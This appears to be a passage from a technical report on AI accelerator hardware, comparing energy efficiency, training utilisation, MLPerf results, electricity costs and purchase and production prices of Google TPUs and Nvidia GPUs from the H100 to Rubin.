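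The BF16 work each chip actually did rose fivefold. Average power per chip, including the host's share, therefore rose only about 1.4-fold, compared with a 1.84-fold rise in TDP. Some of the difference may come from the host processors, whose power doesn't have to rise at the same rate as the accelerator's.

### The Trillium claim

Google's best-known efficiency figure is the 67% increase in energy efficiency that Lohmeyer (2024) lists for Trillium in *Announcing the general availability of Trillium, our sixth-generation TPU*. Google Cloud names the v5e as the baseline. Trillium therefore needs about 60% as much energy as the v5e for the same work (1 ÷ 1.67), a saving of about 40%.

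Later papers sometimes turn this into an energy saving of 67%, which would require a threefold gain in efficiency. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware–Software Co-Design* (Makin and Maliakkal, 2025) says in one passage that Google made each training step 67% more energy-efficient, and in another that it cut energy use per step by 67%.

*Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured power and completed arithmetic across Google's TPU fleet. The v5e used 2.16 kWh per 10^18 FLOP and the v6e used 0.86. This 60% saving was larger than Google had claimed.

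Trillium's advantage over the v5e shrank from about 2.6-fold to 1.8-fold between October 2024 and January 2026, although the hardware was the same. Huang and Patterson report that the v5e's total emissions per operation fell by 43% over that period, as its average utilisation rose by 72%, while Trillium's emissions per operation fell by 20%. Both studies reweight their data to compare chips that are in use for similar shares of the time, but this evidently doesn't remove every difference in how Google uses them. The 67% claim is harder to check, since Lohmeyer doesn't give the workload or say how Google measured power.

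### The long-run trend

*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) finds that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs in 16-bit arithmetic has doubled about every two years. The most efficient chip in its data, Meta's MTIA, performs up to 2.1 trillion FLOP per joule, about the same as the GB200.

EPRI gives the 40% rate a wide confidence interval, 30–60%, because the estimate is based on only nine widely used chips. An earlier analysis by Hobbhahn and colleagues used more than 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023 and found a rate of 26% a year, with an interval of 23–29%. The larger sample gives a more reliable average, but it includes many GPUs that frontier developers wouldn't choose. Over five years, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5.4 at 40% a year and 3.2 at 26%.

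EPRI uses the average, 33%, as its lower scenario. Its higher scenario, 52%, adds one more doubling over five years from a switch to 8-bit training.

Work per joule on Nvidia's recent chips has grown by less than 40% a year when the number format stays the same. It grew by about 28% a year in BF16 from the A100 to the GB200, and by 28–36% a year in FP8 from the H100 to Rubin, depending on Rubin's power mode. About 30% a year therefore seems a better guide for a developer that already trains in FP8, though switching to FP4 could bring a one-off gain if it works at scale. EPRI doesn't expect the theoretical limits of microprocessors to become a constraint for at least another decade.

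Training compute has grown much faster than any of these rates, so the power needed for the largest runs has roughly doubled each year.

### Rated power and average power

TDP is more useful for designing a cooling system than for predicting an electricity bill. Vahdat, Ma and Patterson (2024), in *New Computer Evaluation Metrics for a Changing World*, note that the servers in a data centre rarely all come close to their TDP at the same time. If the operator reserves enough power for every server's TDP, some of the site's capacity will go unused.

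The alternative is oversubscription, where the operator installs more servers than the site could power if they all drew their TDP at once, and slows some of them down in the rare moments when total demand gets too high. This is easier with training than with services that have users waiting for a response. Average power then largely determines how many chips fit into a site. NVIDIA says its power-management software can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same number of megawatts.

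Average power depends on the workload as well as the chip. Schneider and colleagues note that the power of TPU v4s in service can vary by 60%, and that idle machines still use about 60% of their average power. Their fleet measurements include these effects:

| | v4 | v5p | v5e | v6e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean power per TPU (W) | 164 | 331 | 66 | 153 |
| With its share of the host (W) | 292 | 544 | 146 | 272 |
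| kWh per 10^18 FLOP | 1.93 | 1.65 | 2.16 | 0.86 |

More than half of the power in a v5e machine goes to components other than the TPUs, which a comparison of chip TDPs would miss. The energy per operation in the last row is also far higher than peak speeds would suggest. A v5p uses 1.65 kWh per 10^18 FLOP, or about 6 picojoules per operation. Together with the power figures, the last row implies that TPUs across the fleet averaged only about 10–22% of their BF16 peak. These averages include inference and idle time, so a large training run should reach a considerably higher percentage.

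Vahdat and colleagues also want to replace peak performance as a measure. They prefer goodput, which they define as the work a system delivers after losses from underuse and failures. Dividing goodput by the data centre's power gives the useful work a site can do per unit of power.

A hypothetical switch from TPU v3 to v4 illustrates the difference. The v4 delivers about 2.1 times the performance of the v3 on typical training workloads. With another factor of 1.2 assumed for better communication and less downtime, goodput rises 2.5-fold. In this example, goodput per unit of data-centre power rises sixfold, whereas peak performance per watt of TDP rises only about 2.7-fold in Google's series.

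The sixfold figure overstates the newer chip's advantage, because the example allows oversubscription for the v4 but not for the v3, even though an operator could oversubscribe a site of v3s too. The underlying point still holds, and Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that their series uses peak performance and TDP instead of the measured values Vahdat and colleagues recommend.

### From chip to rack to site

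A GB200 rack draws about 130 kW, or roughly 1.8 kW for each of its 72 GPUs. Hashrate Index gives about 190 or 230 kW for a Rubin rack, depending on the power mode. Nvidia plans for a Rubin Ultra rack to draw 600 kW.

In FP8, these figures work out to 2.7 trillion FLOP per joule for the GB200 rack, 5.5 to 6.6 trillion for Rubin and 8.3 trillion for Rubin Ultra. Nvidia's roadmap shows no increase in speed per die for Rubin Ultra, so the gain has to come from lower power per die. Each of the 576 dies in a Rubin Ultra rack uses about 1 kW including overheads, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 kW in a Rubin rack. If Nvidia meets its plan, a buyer with a fixed power supply would get 1.3 to 1.5 times as much peak compute from Rubin Ultra as from Rubin. Putting 600 kW into one rack makes cooling harder and does not itself save energy.

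Counting overheads also widens Blackwell's efficiency lead over Hopper. A GB200 GPU does 47% more BF16 work per joule than an H100 when only the chip's power is counted, and 75% more when all IT power is counted. This is because the other IT equipment draws about 750 W for each 700 W H100, but only about 890 W for each 1,200 W GB200 GPU. For AI data centres as a whole, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of the power.

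### The electricity for one run

A run's electricity use can be estimated as its chip-hours multiplied by the average facility power per chip. The chip-hours are the training compute divided by the useful speed of one chip. The table applies this to a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilisation. It assumes an efficient site, where facility power is 1.2 times IT power and average consumption is three-quarters of peak. The electricity prices, $0.08 to $0.20 per kWh, are the range that Epoch AI uses for xAI's Grok 4 model.

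| | H100 | GPU in a GB200 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 351 million | 139 million |
| Average facility power per chip | 1.31 kW | 1.88 kW |
| Electricity | 458 GWh | 261 GWh |
| Electricity bill | $37–92 million | $21–52 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 100 days | 146,000 | 58,000 |
| Facility power at peak | 255 MW | 145 MW |

The comparison depends on both chips reaching the same utilisation. If Blackwell reached only 30%, its run would take about 349 GWh, and nearly half of the energy saving would be lost.

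The H100 figure agrees well with a benchmark. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports runs of a 175-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s. It combines the measured training speed with an estimate of total cluster power, including cooling, to get 3.63 joules per token in BF16. A model of that size takes about 1.05 trillion FLOP per token, so each operation uses about 3.5 picojoules. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need 480 GWh.

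In FP8, the benchmark used 2.46 joules per token, which would cut the run's energy use to about 325 GWh. FP8 saved about a third of the energy, whereas the H100's peak speeds imply a saving of half. Energy per token can also rise with cluster size. When Patel and Nishball trained a 70-billion-parameter model in FP8, going from 64 to 2,048 H100s raised it by about 7%, judging by the totals they give for a full run.

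Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and 310 GWh, with considerable uncertainty because xAI's public statements were vague. Epoch AI compares this to all the energy, including fuel, that a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The same 310 GWh would supply household electricity to about 29,000 US homes for a year.

Epoch AI puts the total cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million. At its range of electricity prices, the power would cost $25–62 million, or 5–13% of the total. Even if electricity prices doubled, hardware would still make up most of the cost.

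Power capacity limits training much more than the cost of electricity does. A site with 145 MW could complete the example run in 100 days on Blackwell GPUs, but would need 175 days on H100s. The extra electricity for the H100s would cost $16–39 million, which is little compared with the cost of the hardware. Finishing in 100 days on H100s would take another 110 MW, which the site could use only if it had the grid connection or generators to supply it.

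## How much of the gain on paper reaches a real training run?

A new chip with 2.5 times the peak speed of an old one but four-fifths of its utilisation trains a model twice as fast. Published benchmarks suggest that Blackwell's gain over Hopper in real training is close to that example. Rubin's first training results, from November 2026, show it achieving a smaller share of its gain on paper.

### Where the time goes

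Only large matrix multiplications come close to a chip's peak speed. The steps between them, such as rescaling a layer's output, do little arithmetic on each number they read, so the matrix units sit idle while data moves to and from memory. Engineers reduce this idle time by fusing several steps into one routine, which keeps intermediate results on the chip.

Splitting a matrix across too many chips also wastes time, because smaller pieces need more memory traffic for each operation. In Patel and Nishball's benchmark of a 175-billion-parameter model, whose layers are 12,288 numbers wide, splitting across four GPUs worked better than splitting across eight, even though an H100 server has fast links between eight. With four GPUs, each gets a slice 3,072 numbers wide, compared with 1,536 for eight.

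Communication is hardest to overlap with computation in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must cross the network and return at every such layer, and many chips can send tokens to a popular expert at once. On Google Cloud's older H100 service, Patel and Nishball measured utilisation 10% below the market average for a dense 70-billion-parameter model and 15–20% below it for a mixture-of-experts model.

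Pipeline parallelism adds idle time at the start and end of each batch. If the model has p stages and the batch passes through in m pieces, the idle share under a simple schedule is

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 8 stages, the chips idle for 18% of the time with 32 pieces and 5% with 128. The formula assumes that every stage takes the same amount of time. If one takes longer, the others wait for it.

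GPUs can also sit idle while they wait for the CPU that gives them instructions. In a mixture-of-experts model, the CPU traditionally had to find out how many tokens each expert had received before launching the next step. For the June 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, NVIDIA moved this work onto the GPUs. Together with routines that fuse several operations into one, the change made training more than 8% faster on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and 93% faster on the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Overlapping communication with arithmetic more effectively added another 8% on DeepSeek-V3, and dividing work more evenly between pipeline stages added 4%.

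Machine failures are a separate source of lost time. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, and return to the latest one when a machine fails. If each eight-GPU server fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every three and a half hours. If the cluster saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart, each failure wastes about 25 minutes (an average of 15 minutes of lost work plus the restart), and goodput is 88%.

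### Two years of software work on the H100

Patel and Nishball trained the 175-billion-parameter model with successive versions of Nvidia's software, using 128 H100s each time. BF16 utilisation rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% in December 2024, and FP8 utilisation from 29.5% to 39.5%. The first tests came about a year after mass deployment of the H100 began, so early users got less than two-thirds of the BF16 speed that the same chips later reached.

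In the December tests, training was only about 1.5 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, because faster matrix units don't speed up the steps limited by memory or the network.

Adding more H100s lowered utilisation only slightly in these tests. On Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of that generation, utilisation stayed near 54% in BF16 and 43% in FP8 as the cluster grew from 576 to 2,304 GPUs. On the 70-billion-parameter version, going from 64 to 2,048 GPUs lowered BF16 utilisation from 54.5% to 53.7% and FP8 utilisation from 38.1% to 35.5%.

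These tests use weak scaling, in which the batch grows with the cluster and each GPU keeps the same amount of work. This makes high utilization easier to maintain than splitting a fixed batch among more GPUs. Meta's own run of the 405-billion-parameter model, on about 16,000 H100s, reached 41% utilization in BF16, and 38% in a later phase with very long documents. Scale probably explains only part of the gap to 54%, since Meta also had to use older software.

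### From the H100 to Blackwell

Patel and Nishball estimate that the total cost of ownership of a GB200 GPU is 1.6 times that of an H100, so it saves money only if it trains more than 1.6 times as fast. Its peak throughput is 2.5 times as high, so the saving disappears if its utilisation falls to 64% of the H100's.

In August 2025, the copper links that join the 72 GPUs of a rack still failed too often, even after long burn-in tests, and operators complained that the tools for finding the faults were poor. Patel and Nishball count downtime and lost engineering hours as part of the system's cost, both of which a comparison of speeds would leave out.

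Blackwell's software has improved since then. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 went from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion useful FLOP/s per GPU on DeepSeek-V3 in three months of 2026, or from 26% to 33% of its FP8 peak. The H100's FP8 results above work out to about 780 trillion on the 175-billion-parameter model and 850 trillion on Llama 3 405B. These figures allow a rough comparison:

| GB300 relative to H100, in FP8 | On paper | In benchmarks |
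|---|---|---|
| Speed per GPU | 2.5 | 1.9–2.1 |
| Work per dollar of total cost | 1.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Work per joule of IT power | 1.6 | 1.2–1.3 |

The dollar row uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of $1.42 per hour for an H100 and $2.36 for a GB300, which date from different years. The joule row assumes that a GB300 needs the same supporting equipment as a GB200. The speed comparison probably understates the GB300's speed relative to the H100, because the GB300 ran DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, and the H100 figures come from dense models, which are easier to run efficiently.

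Customers' results vary more. According to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, the AI company Cohere trained three times as fast on GB200 racks, and Thinking Machines Lab trained and served models twice as fast on GB300 racks as on the previous generation. A threefold gain over Hopper would exceed the rise in peak speed, so part of it would have to come from better software, larger memory or faster links.

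More memory can speed up training even when peak throughput stays the same. The GB300 has the same BF16 and FP8 peaks as the GB200, yet NVIDIA reports that it trains significantly faster. With more memory, developers can split the model across fewer chips and avoid recalculating intermediate results. The GB300's higher power limit also contributes to the speedup.

### The MLPerf results

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to bring a given model to a target accuracy. Companies submit their own results to MLCommons, the industry body that runs the benchmark. In the round of November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) compared Rubin with an optimised GB300 system on seven tests. Per GPU, Rubin was:

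- 2 times as fast on DeepSeek-V3
- 1.6 times as fast on gpt-oss 20B and Llama 3.1 8B
- 1.5 times as fast at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B and training the image model FLUX.1
- 1.4 times as fast on a recommender system and on reinforcement learning

Rubin's peak speed is 1.6 times the GB300's in BF16, 3.5 times in FP8 and 2.3 times in FP4. If the GB300's 33% utilisation on DeepSeek-V3 also applied in this round, a Rubin twice as fast would reach about 19% of its FP8 peak. Rubin's software is still new, and Nvidia has already cut the times on three of the tests in unofficial reruns.

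The gain per joule is even smaller. If the unofficial power figures for Rubin are right, it does 1.2 to 1.6 times as much work per joule as a GB300 on DeepSeek-V3, and 0.9 to 1.2 times as much on the other tests. A developer with a fixed power supply could gain little from Rubin until the software improves.

The fastest times in MLPerf say less about efficiency, because companies reach them by adding GPUs. Multiplying each time by the number of GPUs makes the cost visible:

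| DeepSeek-V3 result | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, June 2026 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 |
| GB300, November 2026 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| Rubin, November 2026 | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,200 |

Using eight times as many GB300s made training only four times as fast. Newer software in November explains some of the difference. Larger clusters also need larger batches, and a model usually learns less per token from larger batches, so it needs more tokens to reach the target. The loss was smaller on Llama 3.1 405B, where the best time fell from 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs in NVIDIA's November 2025 results to 7.07 minutes on 8,192 in June 2026. That is about 88% of the speed-up that the extra GPUs would ideally bring.

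A frontier run lasts for weeks and can use much larger batches, so it should lose less this way. But it also has to recover from hardware failures, which are rare in a run of a few minutes.

Google (2026) published ten results in the November round, across its Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The most informative result for training compute, discussed below, concerns reinforcement learning.

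### What the percentages measure

Reports of large runs give utilisation (a share of peak speed), goodput (a share of running time) and scaling efficiency. Scaling efficiency compares a large cluster with a smaller one and is 100% if doubling the number of chips doubles the speed.

A 2023 Google Cloud demonstration reached 53% utilisation in BF16 on more than 50,000 TPU v5e chips in about 200 pods. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 57.4% for retraining a small open model on TPUs.

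Lohmeyer's launch post for Trillium reports a scaling efficiency of 99% across 12 pods and 94% across 24 pods (6,144 chips). *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports about 97% for Rubin between 256 and 1,024 GPUs.

Jouppi and colleagues report figures for two of Google's frontier training runs. Goodput was 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several v5p pods in more than one data centre. A similar measure was 97% for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained on the older v4 chips at a smaller scale.

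| Run | Figure | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 TPU v5e chips | 53% | Utilisation |
| Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s | 41% | Utilisation |
| Olmo 3 7B on TPUs | up to 57.4% | Utilisation |
| Trillium, 24 pods | 94% | Scaling efficiency |
| Rubin, 256 to 1,024 GPUs | 97% | Scaling efficiency |
| Gemini 2.5 on several v5p pods | 93% | Goodput |
| Gemini 1.0 on TPU v4 | 97% | Goodput |

A training job can have high scaling efficiency and still have low utilisation. A job that uses 20% of peak on 256 chips and 19.4% on 1,024 has a scaling efficiency of 97%. Goodput doesn't measure utilisation either, but multiplying the two gives the share of peak that a run achieves over its whole duration. A run with 40% utilisation while it is working and 93% goodput achieves 37%.

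The drop from 97% to 93% means the share of lost time more than doubled, from 3% to 7%. That loss is still much smaller than the gap between peak and useful arithmetic, at least with Google's methods for handling failures.

### Routing around failed racks

A TPU pod needs a special defence against failures because each chip exchanges data directly with its neighbours, so a broken machine leaves a gap in the grid. Every four TPUs share a host, an ordinary computer that supplies them with data. An Ironwood pod has 2,304 hosts. If each host worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would be working at once only 10% of the time.

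Since TPU v4, Google has used optical circuit switches to solve this, as Jouppi and colleagues explain. Each rack holds 64 chips, connected by copper cables in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. The cube's six faces have 96 optical links in total, which lead to 48 switches. Tiny mirrors inside each switch steer light from one fibre into another and can change position in milliseconds.

The mirrors therefore determine which cubes are neighbours in the network, wherever the racks stand. If a host fails, Google can replace its cube with a spare and resume the job from the last checkpoint while technicians repair the rack. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, so four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 and leave 16 as spares. According to Jouppi and colleagues, a pod without these switches would probably need spare TPUs and electrical switches in every rack, which could fill nearly half the space.

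Some faults make a machine calculate wrongly without stopping it, which can spoil a model before anyone notices. Ironwood repeats a random sample of its calculations in idle moments and compares the answers. Google removes chips that fail the check.

### The tenfold claim for Rubin

In July 2026, Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave said Rubin generates ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200. The claim concerns inference. Ibarra and colleagues traced the tenfold figure to a comparison with the GB200 on its 2025 software, at about 150 tokens per second for each user. At low speeds, the gain over the same baseline was less than threefold.

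SemiAnalysis then compared CoreWeave's Rubin data with its own July 2026 tests of the GB300. Rubin produced nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times as many at around 200. The ratio reached 5.4 at 300 tokens per second, mainly because the GB300 could barely run that fast. SemiAnalysis had not verified CoreWeave's data, which came from a single pre-production rack running an older model, DeepSeek R1. Rubin's software was still at an early stage, so its lead could grow.

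A second tenfold claim appeared in November, this time against the GB300. Koparkar cites a provisional result on Kimi K3, a much larger open model, with each user getting at least 50 tokens per second. In that test, 32 Rubin GPUs handled 1,024 requests at once, while 48 GB300s handled 48. That is just one request per GB300, which suggests that the GB300s were again near their limit at that speed.

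These gains don't carry over to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from existing text. To generate text, a chip normally reads the model's parameters from memory each time it adds one token to each conversation. In an 8-bit format, each parameter takes up one byte and is used in 2 FLOP per token. At its peak, Rubin does about 910 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte, so about 455 conversations would have to share each reading to keep its matrix units busy. With 32 conversations, the matrix units would be idle more than 90% of the time.

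Rubin has 2.4 times the GB300's memory bandwidth, which helps in inference. In pre-training, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, and faster memory helps only with the smaller steps between the matrix multiplications.

### Where inference speed helps training

Reinforcement learning does depend on inference. In this later phase of training, the model writes many attempts at a task, such as writing code. A program or another model scores them, and software adjusts the model's parameters to make good attempts more likely. If an old chip spent half its time generating attempts and half adjusting parameters, a new chip that did the first four times as fast and the second 1.5 times as fast would make the whole process about 2.2 times as fast.

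In the first measurement, on MLPerf's new reinforcement learning test with the Qwen3.5 397B model, NVIDIA found Rubin only 1.4 times as fast as the GB300, using 64 GPUs of each. One likely reason is that no user is waiting for the model's attempts, so the GB300 can generate many at once, and Rubin's advantage is smallest under those conditions. Immature software may also have slowed Rubin.

Google's result also casts doubt on peak speed as a guide to training speed. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reports in *谷歌云公布了第七代Ironwood TPU的10项测试结果* (2026) that 640 Ironwood chips reached the target in 18.02 minutes. Nvidia's largest Rubin entry took 10.44 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. If both ran the same test, Ironwood needed only 8% more chip-minutes, although Rubin's peak FP8 speed is 3.8 times as high. Rubin's larger cluster probably made it less efficient. Google also generated attempts and updated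 the model at the same time, so its training chips spent less than 3% of the time waiting.

### From first shipment to first large run

The first GB200 racks shipped in late 2024. On 20 August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had completed a large training run on them, and that frontier developers still relied on the H100, the H200 and Google's TPUs. The delay was therefore at least eight months. Engineers had to rewrite Hopper's low-level routines for Blackwell while operators were dealing with the faulty copper links.

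By June 2026, NVIDIA had named Midjourney's v8 image model as trained on a Blackwell cluster. MLPerf entries grew from 5,120 Blackwell GPUs in November 2025 to 10,240 a year later, but these were short tests.

Optical switches let Google put TPUs to work sooner. Jouppi and colleagues recall that a TPU v3 pod was unusable until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place, so one late part delayed the whole pod. With optical switches, each rack can start work once its own 64 chips pass their tests.

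Rubin should also have a shorter delay than the GB200, because developers can reuse routines written for Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues point out that Nvidia has simplified the rack's wiring and gained experience with its copper links. Cloud companies were already offering Rubin in November 2026, but its largest MLPerf entry used only 1,024 GPUs. If Rubin took as long as the GB200, its first large training run would finish no earlier than mid-2027.

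## What does a chip cost, and how much compute does a dollar buy?

Buyers paid about $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 and about $42,000 for a GB300 in 2025. Google pays about $12,000 for an Ironwood chip, which has 92% of the GB300's peak FP8 performance. The compute a dollar buys therefore depends on the buyer as well as the chip.

The prices in this table are Epoch AI's estimates for the accelerator, excluding its share of the server's cost. The last two columns show peak speed divided by price, in billions of FLOP/s per dollar.

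| Chip | Year of sale | Price | Range | BF16 per dollar | FP8 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $12,000 | $10,000–15,000 | 26 | none |
| H100/H200 | 2023 | $30,000 | $27,000–35,000 | 33 | 66 |
| H100/H200 | 2024 | $28,000 | $25,000–32,000 | 35 | 71 |
| H100/H200 | 2025 | $26,000 | $22,000–30,000 | 38 | 76 |
| GB200 | 2024–2025 | $37,300 | $33,000–42,000 | 67 | 134 |
| GB300 | 2025 | $42,300 | $38,000–49,000 | 59 | 118 |
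| TPU v5e | 2023–2024 | $2,700 | $2,000–3,500 | 73 | none |
| TPU v5p | 2023–2025 | $6,000 | $5,000–7,600 | 77 | 77 |
| TPU v6e | 2024–2025 | $4,100 | $3,400–5,000 | 224 | 224 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | $12,000 | $9,800–14,700 | 192 | 385 |

Most of these chips have no list price. The best evidence for Hopper prices comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold four million Hopper GPUs outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that the same chips brought in about $126 billion, which would be closer to $30,000 each, though some of that revenue probably came from server parts.

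Epoch AI uses a release price of $34,000 for the H100 when comparing it with older chips, but that price may include part of a server as well as the chip. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that a complete eight-GPU H100 server cost $34,000 per GPU, of which $24,000 was for the GPU itself.

Epoch AI estimated Blackwell's price by subtracting the cost of networking from reported rack prices. The result fits Huang's statement in March 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The TPU prices are less certain because Google doesn't disclose what it pays. Other estimates for Ironwood range from $8,000 to $13,000.

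Nvidia publishes no price for Rubin. Based on peak speeds, a developer training in BF16 gets more compute per dollar from Rubin than from a GB200 only if Rubin costs less than about $60,000. In FP8, the threshold is about $130,000.

### A measure weighted by sales

In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how much computing performance the average dollar bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. It first gives each chip a score:

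score = peak operations per second × bits per number

The H100's score is 15.8 quadrillion bit-operations per second in both BF16 and FP8. Multiplying by the bits stops a chip from gaining merely because its maker quotes a narrower format. For each quarter, Epoch AI then adds up all the chips sold, 24 models in total:

performance per dollar = sum of (score × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

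A chip on which buyers spend a lot therefore counts for more than one that sells in small numbers.

Performance per dollar rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. The rate is 45% if prices are not adjusted for inflation.

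Until mid-2024, the growth was only 6% a year, about what the falling price of the H100 would produce without new chips. It then rose to roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, whose share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% at the end of 2025. Extending the 49% trend means assuming that another generation will arrive on time and sell as quickly as Blackwell did.

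### What FP4 adds to the result

Readers can check which number format Epoch AI used from its scores for individual chips. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on GB200s bought 1.76 times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s at $26,000 each, and a dollar spent on GB300s bought 2.33 times as much.

The H100 delivers about 609 billion bit-operations per second per dollar at that price. The GB200's score is 40 quadrillion in BF16, FP8 and FP4 alike. Its price must therefore be

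40 quadrillion ÷ (1.76 × 609 billion) = $37,300

The GB300's score is 40 quadrillion in BF16 or FP8 but 60 quadrillion in FP4, because Nvidia raised only the FP4 speed. Epoch AI must have used the FP4 score, since it implies a price of $42,300, which is within Epoch AI's range. The lower score would imply $28,200, less than the GB200 costs.

Few developers are known to train large models in FP4. At 16 or 8 bits, the GB300's ratio to the H100 falls from 2.33 to 1.55, and a dollar spent on the GB300 buys 12% less peak performance than a dollar spent on the GB200. Buyers pay about $5,000 more for the GB300 to get extra memory and faster FP4, which mainly helps inference.

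The change matters for the overall trend because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. Fitting a trend to Epoch AI's quarterly data reproduces Epoch's 49% rate. The table shows how that rate changes when the GB300 is scored at BF16 or FP8 and everything else stays the same.

| Growth in performance per dollar, 2023–2025 | GB300 scored in FP4 | GB300 scored in BF16 or FP8 |
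|---|---|---|
| All chips | 49% a year | 40% a year |
| Nvidia's A100, Hopper and Blackwell chips | 48% a year | 36% a year |

The rapid growth rate after mid-2024 also falls, from about 93% to 67% a year. These lower rates could apply to a training run that stays in one number format. A developer that switches from BF16 to FP8 also gets a one-time increase of up to 2x in FLOP per dollar.

The same adjustment applies to Epoch AI's comparison with Nvidia's P100 of 2016. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100. It does roughly 200 times the work, measured in bit-operations, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. In BF16 or FP8, it does about 133 times the work and is about 24 times as cost-effective. The hundredfold gain from the P100 to the H100 is not directly comparable with these figures, because it counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one.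 In bit-operations, that gain is about 53-fold.

### Comparison with the longer trend

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 overview of AI chips, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. This is growth of 32% a year, which is below the 36–66% interval.

Scoring the GB300 in BF16 or FP8 closes about half of the gap. Leaving out the chips of Google, Amazon and others closes another quarter, because their low prices raise the average as they sell more. The remaining difference of 36% against 32% is small for a three-year sample. The two studies also measure different things, since the longer trend follows successive chip generations and the newer study follows spending. The newer study runs from the H100's first year to a market dominated by Blackwell, so it covers one complete change of generation, and a jump like that raises the measured growth rate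 more over three years than over ten.

Both rates are based on peak speeds, and the newer study counts chips when they are sold, which can be months before they start running. It also holds each chip's price constant, except for the H100/H200, so it leaves out later discounts on Blackwell.

### What a chip costs to make

An AI chip costs much less to produce than its selling price. Epoch AI estimates a production cost of about $6,400 for a B200 and $3,480 for an H200. These estimates cover the package and its board, but not servers, networking or buildings.

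Memory is the largest part. The table shows what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent on the parts of their AI chips.

| Part | 2024 | 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 13% |
| Packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 16% |
| High-bandwidth memory | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 60% |
| Boards, power parts and other items | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 10% |
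| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | |

The two dies that do the arithmetic in a B200 cost only about $700 to $1,200. TSMC charges about $17,500 for a wafer of the kind used for Blackwell, and a wafer has room for roughly 60 dies of the largest printable size. Epoch AI estimates that 50–85% of dies work, depending on their size, so each working die costs about $340 to $580.

TSMC next attaches the dies and memory stacks to a shared base, in a process called CoWoS. A packaging wafer costs $12,000 for Hopper and the TPUs, and $17,000 for the more complex version that Blackwell needs. If this step fails, TSMC has to throw away the dies and memory already attached, so a lower packaging yield also raises the cost of dies and memory per working chip.

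Memory costs roughly $10 to $20 per gigabyte. At $15, the GB300's 288 GB come to about $4,300. The chip designer's margin then multiplies the cost. With a gross margin of 75%, about Nvidia's average, the price is four times the production cost:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

An extra gigabyte that costs Nvidia $15 therefore adds $60 to the price. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to estimate that about 100 GB of extra memory makes a B300 about $6,000 more expensive than a B200, which is close to the $5,000 difference between the prices derived above. Demand for memory has since exceeded supply, so memory may now cost more.

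### Why a TPU looks six times as cheap

By Epoch AI's measure, a dollar spent on TPU v6e chips at the end of 2025 bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia H100s. The v6e has 93% of the H100's peak BF16 performance, but it costs Google $4,100, compared with $26,000 for an H100.

Google designs the TPU's architecture and buys the finished chips from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders production from TSMC. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's margin at about 60%, which means Google pays about 2.5 times the production cost. Nvidia's customers pay a considerably larger markup. The GB200's price of $37,300 is 5.8 times the production cost of a B200, a gross margin of 83%. That is higher than Nvidia's company-wide average, perhaps because the price still includes some server parts. Nvidia's margin also has to cover chip design and software, which Google pays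 for separately.

Most of Ironwood's advantage over Blackwell in performance per dollar comes from these margins, because Google buys chips it designed itself. The chips have similar peak speeds, and both Ironwood and the B200 have about 192 GB of memory. Ironwood delivers 2.9 times as much BF16 performance per dollar as the GB200 at purchase prices, but only about 1.3 times as much as the B200 at production cost.

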